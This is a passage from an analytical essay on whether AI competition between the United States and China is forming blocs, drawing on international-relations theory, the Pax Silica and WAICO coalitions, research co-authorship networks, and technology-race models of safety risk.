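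Other researchers have used a measure called *modularity*, which compares the share of ties that fall within groups with the share expected by chance. Suppose A and B form one group of powers and C and D another. The table shows the effect of adding ties between the groups.

| Ties that exist | Modularity of the split between AB and CD |
|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | 0.50 |
| A–B, C–D and A–C | 0.17 |
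| A–B, C–D, A–C and B–D | 0 |

With the number of powers fixed at four, one tie across the divide removes two thirds of the modularity, and a second removes the rest. Modularity is therefore close to a measure of what Deutsch and Singer meant by cross-cutting ties, although it treats all ties as equally important unless researchers weight some more heavily.

In *Trading Communities, the Networked Structure of International Relations, and the Kantian Peace* (2013), Yonatan Lupu and Vincent Traag used modularity to find groups of countries that trade heavily among themselves. Two countries in the same trading community were less likely to fight, even after accounting for their direct trade. One reason is that a war would also hurt their common trading partners, who therefore have an interest in stopping it. This could explain why Huelshof and Soltvedt found nothing when they looked at each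 pair in isolation.

If belonging to the same trading community makes war between two countries less likely, countries in different communities lack that protection. A world with several trading communities could therefore resemble a world of blocs, with peace inside each community and a higher risk of war between them.

In *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (2015), Skyler Cranmer, Elizabeth Menninga and Peter Mucha measured how far the international system had split into separate communities. They combined ties of trade, shared membership of international organisations, and joint democracy. The more fragmented the system was, the more violent conflict between states followed. Fragmentation improved their statistical model more than established measures of the system did. Joint democracy contributed little, so trade and shared membership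 of organisations seem to account for most of the result.

They also ran *Granger tests*, which check whether earlier fragmentation helps predict conflict after accounting for earlier conflict, and found that it did. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but governments can break ties because they are already planning to fight. Japan and Germany both announced in 1933 that they would leave the League of Nations. Japan invaded China in 1937, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The system became more fragmented before the wars, but staying in the League would hardly have changed what either government wanted.

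Most conflicts in large network studies are also much smaller than a great-power war. Singer warned in 1981 that the causes of conflict, which is common, are not necessarily the causes of war, which is rare. Trade may discourage two medium-sized countries from escalating a border dispute but make little difference to a great power that believes its survival is at stake.

### How much can so few wars show?

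By a common count, Europe's great powers fought one another in only six wars between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the War of Italian Unification, the Seven Weeks War, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Researchers can add wars against smaller states, or wars from other continents and earlier centuries, but then they are no longer studying quite the same thing.

Wayman's five-year readings give only about a dozen observations for the twentieth century, and the world wars dominate them. Suppose that two of twelve periods contained equally huge wars and the other ten contained none. The correlation would be −0.56 if the two wars followed unusually large moves towards blocs, averaging about 1.25 standard deviations from the mean. It would mostly reflect those two wars, because what happened in the ten peaceful periods would hardly affect it unless it changed that average.

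The First World War may have affected the result in another way. The major powers were divided into blocs in 1913, and the war that followed was enormous. By 1920 the war had destroyed some of those blocs, and the next five years were far more peaceful because the war was over. In Wayman's calculation, these changes support the theory, which predicts less war when powers move away from blocs, even though the breakup of the blocs did not cause the fall in war. Wayman's data show the same pattern in both centuries, with war tending to come before a dispersal of alliances.

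Tight blocs may also be a symptom of the hostility that leads to war, since governments form alliances because they are afraid. France and Russia became allies in the 1890s because both were worried about Germany. Without their alliance, Russia's quarrel with Austria-Hungary might have stayed in the east, but Germany might also have been more willing to attack France or Russia. Counting alliances can't show which is more likely.

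These problems affect studies of blocs and studies of power differently. A government can join or leave an alliance within months in response to a threat, so reverse causation is a serious worry when alliances change shortly before a war. Population and industry change too slowly for a government to rearrange them in a crisis. But a condition that lasts for decades can't explain why war broke out in a particular year, a point Singer made about war in general. The distribution of power might still affect how many wars occur over a century, but because it changes so slowly, a century of data is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

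Dividing the data in 1900 makes each sample even smaller, and nobody has shown that the causes of war changed then. Wayman finished his theory and circulated it among colleagues before looking at any data, so he could not have shaped his hypotheses to fit the results. But he came up with his explanation for the nineteenth century afterwards, so it needs a separate test.

Measures of blocs don't always agree either. Wayman compared nine of them and found that some of those covering all states were negatively correlated with one another. The measures covering only the major powers were much more consistent. This gives his twentieth-century result somewhat more weight than Bueno de Mesquita's opposite one, particularly since Deutsch and Singer were mainly concerned with large wars.

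One way around reverse causation is to look at a bloc that broke up for internal reasons. The Soviet Union and China split largely over ideology, leadership and nuclear aid. In 1969 the two countries fought on their border, and there was some fear of a nuclear war. Within three years, President Nixon had visited Beijing and signed an arms-control treaty in Moscow. As the bloc dissolved, America's relations with both countries improved, while the relationship between the Soviet Union and China became much more dangerous. Wayman's score would record only that the major powers had moved away from blocs and that no great war followed.

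## How many AI powers are there, and how are they tied together?

AI has two poles in late 2026, the United States and China. The EU, the UK, India and the Gulf states all have something the leaders want, but none of them can build a leading AI system without suppliers in one of the two countries, usually the United States. It is harder to judge how far the world has split into blocs. The United States and China have each founded a coalition, and only one country is known to have joined both. But the American coalition isn't binding, and researchers in several countries have grown closer to colleagues on both sides.

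### Who can build a leading model?

Training a leading model takes researchers, money, electricity and a very large number of specialised chips. The United States and China together employ about 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and hold about 90% of its computing power. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that American companies make the most powerful models. Chinese companies follow with cheaper models, many of them *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them.

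By Wayman's standard, a system is bipolar if the top two powers together hold more than half of the total. AI computing is about as bipolar by this measure as a system can be. It is also bipolar by a second test, because no other state could tip the balance by joining one side. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's computing power, China has 20% and everyone else has 10%. If every other country pooled its computers with China's, the United States would still have more than twice as much.

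An uneven split like this raises the question of whether China is a pole at all. Wayman's measure can't settle this, because it gives 90% both for two shares of 45% and for a split of 80% to 10%. The strongest evidence against counting China as a pole is in chips. Atlas Institute (2025) described China as several generations behind in semiconductors, and American export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of its reach. But Chinese companies train competitive models anyway, and the US government can't switch those models off. China also has near-monopolies in some of the minerals that chips require, and *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it used them to retaliate during the tariff war. Because China can act by its own means, it counts as a pole, though it is the weaker of the two, and that inequality would worry Mearsheimer.

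The supply chain for chips is less concentrated in the two leading countries. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, while American companies lead in chip design and design software. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. These are *chokepoints*, where one supplier can hold up everyone else. Newcomers can't easily bypass them, since a chip factory often costs more than $10 billion.

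A country that controls a chokepoint has a veto over the technology but can't necessarily build it. In principle, the Netherlands could stop the most advanced chip factories from expanding by refusing to export ASML's machines. But those machines contain American parts, and American pressure led the Dutch government to keep the most advanced ones from China. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Neither could easily use its veto against Washington, so they are not poles, though they have bargaining power, possibly a lot of it.

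Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no *middle power* (a state or union with real weight in AI but without the scale of the two leaders) can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. Its assessment of what middle powers could do together is more optimistic.

### What happens when Washington cuts off access?

In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that it would give governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version for the public. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to do this on 12 June, and the models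 returned on 1 July. The government also got OpenAI to limit access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, and later lifted that restriction too.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France during those nineteen days. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. The other six members, all American allies, were therefore discussing the terms on which the United States might let them use its technology.

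The harm from a cut-off depends partly on what a country gets from abroad. Access to a model that runs on an American company's servers can end in a day. A data centre in Paris full of American chips would keep running after an export ban, but it couldn't buy newer chips. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that users have already downloaded, which is one reason Chinese models appeal to governments that don't trust Washington.

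The effect of losing access also depends on the alternatives. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones the *frontier premium*. If the premium is small, a ministry that loses Mythos can switch to something nearly as good. If it is large and progress is fast, a few weeks without the best systems may leave a country's banks and hospitals with much weaker tools than their attackers have. Winter-Levy and colleagues call this combination "Chokepoint World" and expect that the United States would then restrict its best systems much more aggressively.

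The relationship resembles the one Waltz saw at Suez. The June order was aimed at a company instead of an allied government, but it too depended on the allies having no equally good alternative. Deutsch and Singer counted only independent actors, so a country in this position adds less to their count than its wealth or talent would suggest. Restoring access on 1 July did not change that, because the same officials could issue the order again.

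### Is any middle power a pole?

The middle powers' plans show how far behind the leaders they are. Most of the figures below date from 2025, when several governments announced large programmes.

| | Computing power | Best-known developer | Special strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Plan for up to five sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, costing about €20 billion | Mistral, in France | ASML and a market of about 450 million people |
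| UK | Plan to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 | Google DeepMind | Research and model testing |
| India | About 38,000 chips for shared use, in a programme of about $1.25 billion over five years | Sarvam | Engineers and a very large market |
| Gulf states | Plan for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | G42, in the United Arab Emirates | Money and cheap energy |

Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, 64 times what India's programme would spend in five years. All four depend mainly on chips that American companies design.

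**The European Union** is the most plausible candidate, because a union can be a pole if it acts as one. It has ASML, a serious developer in Mistral, and the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering a model in the EU. In 2025 ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder, which at least connected Europe's two best assets. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission joined the American coalition in June 2026, shortly after adopting a Technological Sovereignty Package with a new law to strengthen Europe's chip supply. So the EU was trying to depend less on foreign technology while tying itself more closely to its main foreign supplier.

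The EU's member states are stronger than the union itself. The Dutch government issues export licences for ASML's machines, and France and Germany each have their own industrial plans. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining power, and that a divided Europe is easier for the United States to manage. If Europe pooled its money and could credibly threaten to withhold ASML's machines, it might become a pole of some kind, but it would still need someone to make the chips.

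**The United Kingdom** has excellent researchers, but foreign companies own much of what they have built. Google bought DeepMind, a London company that is one of the world's leading AI laboratories, in 2014. The Japanese investor SoftBank owns most of Arm, a chip designer based in Cambridge. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a twentieth of the number the EU plans for a single site. The government's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test leading models, but it relies on American companies for access to them.

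**India** is probably the most independent of the four and the furthest from the frontier. It was a leader of the non-aligned countries that Deutsch and Singer had in mind in 1964, and it still belongs to some groups with the United States and others with China. But in February 2026 it signed up to the American coalition Pax Silica at an AI summit it was hosting. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it signed there because the coalition had always been more about AI than about semiconductors. Carnegie also sees the coalition as the front end of an effort to promote the "American technology stack", everything from chips to applications. India could gain a lot from such a deal, though its new data centres would then depend on decisions in Washington.

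**The Gulf states** have the money and energy that the other three lack. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first international partner in Stargate, a huge data-centre project led by OpenAI. Chatham House says the UAE chose to align with the United States "from a position of strength".

The UAE had to give up some independence to gain computing power. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, promised to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In February 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, and offered it as a model for other countries. A government that accepts such a system gains computing power but loses much of its freedom to use it against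 Washington's wishes. The UAE could therefore become one of the world's largest hosts of AI chips without adding much to the number of independent actors, as Deutsch and Singer count them.

Treating the Gulf as one AI power is inaccurate, because the other Gulf governments differ in their ties to the American coalition. Qatar belongs to it, Bahrain has signed only a related statement, and Saudi Arabia, the largest economy among them, had neither joined the coalition nor signed the statement by late 2026.

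None of the four is a pole, but they might still change how fast the two leaders race, because a country can have something both leaders want without matching them.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. The Elcano Royal Institute lists its first members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the UAE, the UK and Australia. By the second summit in June 2026, membership had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

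Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls. But the declaration isn't binding. Bean reports that critics have also called the group unfocused, centred on the United States, and inconsistent for leaving out Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is better placed than the alternatives.

At the June summit, 35 governments and other bodies also signed a looser text, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is barely a page long. The signatories favour "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and hope to ease the flow of venture capital between them. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack". They do not mention China, and nothing in the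 text stops them from joining another group.

### China's organisation

Three weeks later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. By mid-August the agreement had 38 signatories, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

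WAICO's stated purpose differs from Pax Silica's. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that its founders want it to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that, at the accompanying conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

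The two texts do not obviously conflict, so a country could, in principle, sell minerals through one group and discuss safety standards in the other. The membership lists, however, look much more like camps. The EU, the UK, India, the UAE and Qatar are on the American side, while China's partners include many countries that want affordable AI and have little hope of building it themselves. China's group has more members, but the American group's members have most of the money, talent and chip factories outside the US and China.

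Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks this explains why the two governments talk so differently. In ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), he says that Beijing has to court third countries, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. China loses little by being open when most rich countries are in the other group. The United States has more to lose by being exclusive, because it may push away countries that would otherwise work with both.

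### Did Washington make countries choose?

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The letter did not name China, but it said that countries in China's framework could not also be in Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said, describing signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment rather than a membership subscription. According to the reprint of the Reuters story, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the aim was to deprive China of resources in the race to build the most advanced AI.

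The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether the wording would change. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It remains unclear whether the department ever sent the letter.

The department made its position public anyway. By late October, ABC News reported, it was saying that no country could count as a trusted partner if it was "substantively engaging" in projects built on a rival vision of advanced AI. The word "substantively" leaves some room. A government that does little more than attend WAICO's meetings might be able to stay in both groups, but one that runs its ministries on Chinese systems probably couldn't.

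The Chinese government answered that its own organisation was open to everyone. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese observers who called the American demand a zero-sum manoeuvre that could split the world's AI supply chains. They also said that AI development "calls for multipolarity". This view suits China as the weaker of two poles, but it is close to what Deutsch and Singer would have said.

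In November, the United States and nine partners signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, to protect sensitive AI technology and infrastructure. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Israel was among the signatories, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). A smaller group within a loose coalition has therefore begun to work more closely together. Bueno de Mesquita's results for the twentieth century suggest that such tightening matters more than the number of blocs.

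### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. On 25 June its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the founding of WAICO.

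This is normal for Kazakhstan, which has Russia to its north and China to its east and calls its approach a "multi-vector" foreign policy. It has many minerals to offer. According to the Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025. Kazakh uranium made up 28% of what American civilian reactors received that year, second only to Canada's. The country also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum, and a mining company there plans to build a plant that would make 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips.

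Kazakhstan has economic ties to both the United States and China. It has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, since the first is the maximum value of a multi-year project and the second is one year's investment across the whole economy. But at the 2025 rate, Chinese companies would invest $10 billion in less than four years, so losing either partner would be expensive for Kazakhstan.

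Kazakhstan's ties to the United States and China don't necessarily create a tie between those two countries. Both may want Kazakhstan to keep exporting uranium, which gives them a shared interest in its stability. But each would also benefit if the other couldn't get the uranium. In a race for resources, this second interest may well be stronger, and the leaked letter suggests that the US government thinks so.

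Deutsch and Singer's arithmetic also leaves out how heavily a leading power might penalize a smaller one for keeping ties to both sides. Kazakhstan enjoys the benefits of both groups if Washington lets it stay in both, but if Washington insists on a choice, Kazakhstan keeps only the more valuable membership. A cross-cutting tie then disappears, although the number of countries is the same.

Expelling Kazakhstan would also do the United States some harm. Kazakhstan supplies more than a quarter of the uranium for American reactors, which would be hard to replace, and expelling the group's first Central Asian member would embarrass the officials who celebrated its arrival in June. Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups in late October. "We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, but she also called the country's position very precarious.

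The bigger tie is the direct one between the United States and China. American companies need Chinese minerals, and Chinese companies want American chips, so each government can hurt the other and has reason to be careful. Pax Silica is meant partly to free its members from dependence on China, while China is trying to make its own chips. If both efforts succeed, the two countries will have less to fight over, as Waltz would say, but they will also have less to lose from a conflict.

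### How far have blocs formed?

Wayman's bloc score is the number of groups divided by the number of powers. For six AI actors (the United States, China, the EU, the UK, India and the Gulf states, represented here by the UAE), the score depends heavily on which ties are counted.

| Ties that count as a bloc | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Six separate actors | 6/6 = 1 |
| Defence pacts | The US, the UK and most of the EU; the other three alone | 4/6 = 0.67 |
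| Pax Silica | Everyone except China; China alone | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The lowest score is the most alarming but also the least reliable, because Pax Silica is a non-binding agreement about supply chains, and India has not promised to support the United States on anything else. Still, the two groups share fewer members than chance would predict. If 24 of the world's roughly 195 states joined one group at random and 38 joined the other, four or five would be in both. In August 2026 only one was. The shortfall suggests that countries were already sorting themselves into camps before the letter leaked. It doesn't prove that either leader has forced anyone to choose, since older alliances, income and geography could explain most of it.

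The move towards blocs may matter more than how far it has gone. Neither coalition existed in November 2025. Wayman's twentieth-century results are limited, but they give some reason to worry about this move, although an agreement about minerals is very different from a military alliance.

### Who writes papers with whom?

AI researchers, like governments, have foreign partners. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) mapped the ties between countries' AI researchers. From OpenAlex, an open database of scientific work, they collected nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021, plus about 1.2 million other papers that cited them. For each year they built two networks, one linking countries whose researchers had written papers together and the other linking countries whose papers cited each other.

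Raw totals would mislead, because large countries have more papers with nearly everyone. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 were only about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore asked how many joint papers two countries would have if they chose partners at random, given how many partners and papers each had in total. They generated 500 random networks for each year and compared them with the real one:

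z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation

If two countries have 210 joint papers, and the random networks give them 100 on average with a standard deviation of 50, z is 2.2. Gallo and colleagues counted a tie as significant if its z averaged above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly its neighbours or countries with strong historical links to it. The United States and China had no significant tie with each other.

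The American and Chinese networks have been moving apart since the 2000s, in both joint papers and citations. Since 2008, the two countries have written more AI papers together than any other pair, and the number has kept rising, though more slowly than the growth of their research would predict. This relative decline matters more for bloc division, because it shows each country's researchers turning increasingly to others. But the absolute number may matter more for Deutsch and Singer's claim that a tie gives both sides something to lose.

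Gallo and colleagues then looked at how the other leading research countries had moved between 2000 and 2021.

| Movement | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US and away from China | UK, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China and away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, with no clear trend for the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

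The six countries in the second row are the study's bridges. They could keep ideas moving between the poles and, Gallo and colleagues hope, make it easier to agree on rules. But the table shows only which way countries moved, not where they ended up. India, for example, moved sharply away from the United States but still had a significant research tie with it in 2017 to 2021. Gallo and colleagues thought India might be emerging as a new pole of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is a pole in AI itself.

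Some of the groupings are also uncertain. When Gallo and colleagues used a version of their method that corrects for random variation in countries' totals, Australia moved towards both leaders, while Russia and Saudi Arabia moved away from the United States. The division between the United States and China remained, and so did the six bridges.

Countries' research ties differ considerably from their diplomatic ties. India, Singapore and South Korea moved towards China in research, but their governments joined the American coalition. Japan, the Netherlands and Israel, three of the six bridges, were among its first members. This is roughly the pattern Deutsch and Singer hoped for, in which countries side with one power for some purposes and are closer to the other for different ones. The drawback in Europe is that the EU's most productive research countries have been moving away from one another.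 France and Germany may each be useful to one or both leading powers, but that makes it harder for the EU to act together.

Research ties may also be easy to cut. Between 2018 and 2022, the US government's China Initiative investigated researchers in the United States over their links to China. Losing a joint paper would also worry a finance minister much less than losing a uranium contract. All the AI papers in the study appeared before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, and before either coalition existed. If governments now ask scientists to choose sides too, these ties may already be weaker than the data suggest.

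## What do models of a technology race say about adding competitors?

In the hostile spiral that Deutsch and Singer had in mind, each government arms because it fears a particular rival, so anything that distracts it from that rival slows its arming. But in a race for a prize, such as the race to develop a new drug, a company has to hurry if anyone else might get there first, whatever it thinks of its competitors. AI development has elements of both, since Washington fears what Beijing might do with better AI but would want the lead even without that fear. In most models of technology races, an extra competitor increases the danger or changes very little, though under a few assumptions it reduces the danger.

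### A race without hostility

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition an "arms race", mainly because AI has uses across the whole economy and is not a particular weapon. Many prefer "technology race". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2023) argues that the winner of such a race may suddenly gain a large advantage, and that the work itself can cause a disaster, as when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. States also have more control over this danger than over the outbreak of war, because they can develop the technology more slowly.

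*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. The paper attributes the race to ψ being above zero. But in the formula, each extra unit of a country's own capability adds one unit of security whatever the value of ψ. If new powers drew the country's attention away from its opponent until ψ was close to zero, it would still gain just as much security from building more capability.

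### How hard does each rival try?

In a standard contest model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, several rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each one's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. If a rival makes an effort x, at a cost of 1 per unit, and all the rivals together make an effort X, it can expect to gain:

(x / X)V − x

Each rival does best to stop adding effort once the extra chance of winning is worth less than the extra effort. With n equal rivals, each stops at an effort of V(n − 1)/n², where V is the value of winning.

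| Equal rivals | Effort by each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.5V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V |
| 4 | 0.19V | 0.75V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.8V |

Going from two rivals to five reduces each one's effort by 36%, because each is less likely to win, but raises total effort by 60%. Whether this makes the race safer depends on which projects can cause a disaster. If only the most advanced one can, the leader's effort matters more, but if any project can, total effort does.

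These figures assume that the newcomers are as good as the leaders. Suppose instead that a weaker third party enters a race against two equal leaders and must spend more than they do on each unit of effort.

| Third party's cost per unit (leaders pay 1) | Effort by each leader | Effort by the third party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222V | 0.222V |
| 1.2 | 0.234V | 0.156V |
| 1.5 | 0.245V | 0.082V |
| 2 or more | 0.25V | 0 |

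If the third party's costs are 1.5 times the leaders', its entry reduces each leader's effort by only 2%. If its costs are twice theirs, it stays out. The leaders' total effort is 0.5V, so a small effort x would give the third party a chance of about x/(0.5V) of winning the prize V, and that chance is worth 2x. If each unit of effort costs it 2 or more, it has no reason to compete. The middle powers' reliance on American or Chinese suppliers suggests that their costs are well above this limit.

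The result changes if the two leaders are unequal. Suppose the second power's costs are twice the first's. The first makes an effort of 0.222V and the second 0.111V. If another power joins with the same costs as the second, the first raises its effort to 0.24V because its lead is less secure, while the second lowers its effort to 0.08V, the same as the newcomer's. The United States is ahead of China, so it might hurry more if a second serious challenger appeared.

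The Tullock model leaves out a lot. It has one prize and nothing for second place, although Chinese companies do good business with AI models somewhat behind the best. The rivals choose their effort once and can't respond to each other later. Most importantly, the model doesn't include safety. A laboratory that spends twice as much could spend the extra money on testing, and a laboratory could also speed up without spending more, by skipping tests.

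### *Racing to the Precipice*

An early model that includes safety came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

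- **Its own AI succeeds:** 1.
- **Another team's AI succeeds:** 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams, from 0 to 1.
- **Disaster:** 0.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because a company that has no ill will toward its competitors but wants the profits for itself also has an e above zero. A team has an e of zero only if it doesn't care at all who wins, and then it has no reason to cut corners.

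The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters relative to recklessness. If μ is 6, the best possible team can be six points ahead of the worst, and the worst can make up only one of those points by dropping every precaution.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two balance when s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is:

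1 − μ/(en)

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, and only the winner's carelessness matters. The temptation to cut corners stays the same, but each team expects less harm from doing so. If μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. Adding teams therefore creates no risk until en exceeds μ. With μ at 2 and e at 0.5, four teams can race without any risk, but a fifth raises the risk to 20%.

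When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. That lead tends to shrink as teams are added, averaging a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five, so extra teams always raise the risk.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Teams that know they are weak take risks, while strong ones can be careful. Extra teams still raise the risk if skill matters little, but they lower it if skill matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first in a large field. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with e set to 0.5.

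| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8% | 12% | 19% |

Extra teams lower the risk only in races that are already fairly safe. With e at 0.5, a third team helps only when μ is above about 2.7, and by then the risk with two teams is already below 11%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge, and thought that splitting them up would be useful only in very specific situations.

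The model also assumes that the best score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Later researchers relaxed both assumptions.

### Luck, secrecy and frustrated laggards

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, a 62% chance when it is 5 and a 73% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds more. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best score always wins, so decisiveness is infinite and the estimated risks are probably too high for a technology that still depends heavily on luck.

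Luck also changes the effect of secrecy. In the paper's main example, the two states are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, unless decisiveness is above about 6. The paper illustrates the danger of ignorance with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A world with more secret AI programmes would give governments more chances to misjudge a rival's strength.

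Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that each state invests less in safety when the loser's precautions affect the risk too, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. Each pays for all of its own precautions, but they now cover only part of the danger. With five states, each would control an even smaller part. But the model has only two states, and neither can stay out of the race. They point out that most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, so most middle powers may choose to stay out of an AI race too.

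One model, in the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), does have results for three states. The states learn about a technology over time and decide when to use it. Each can wait until it understands the technology fully, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or gamble on the most powerful version it can build. In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A state that is too far behind to have much chance gives up, and a state that has caught up can take some care. The dangerous state is the *frustrated laggard*, which is behind, strongly averse to losing, and still able to win by cutting corners on safety.

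With three states, the safest arrangement depends on enmity and on how well a laggard's weaker technology works.

| Enmity and the laggard's technology | Safest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Either is low | One leader and two laggards |
| Both are in the middle range | Sometimes two level leaders and one laggard |
| Both are high | All three level |

The middle row looks most like a future in which China has caught up with the United States and a middle power is some way behind. But the table only compares arrangements of three states, so it doesn't show whether two leaders would be safer without the third. Stafford and colleagues suspected they would be, at least if states could no longer keep secrets from each other. Two evenly matched powers may both wait because each has a good chance of winning safely, and each new competitor shrinks that chance.

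### Can rivals agree to go slowly?

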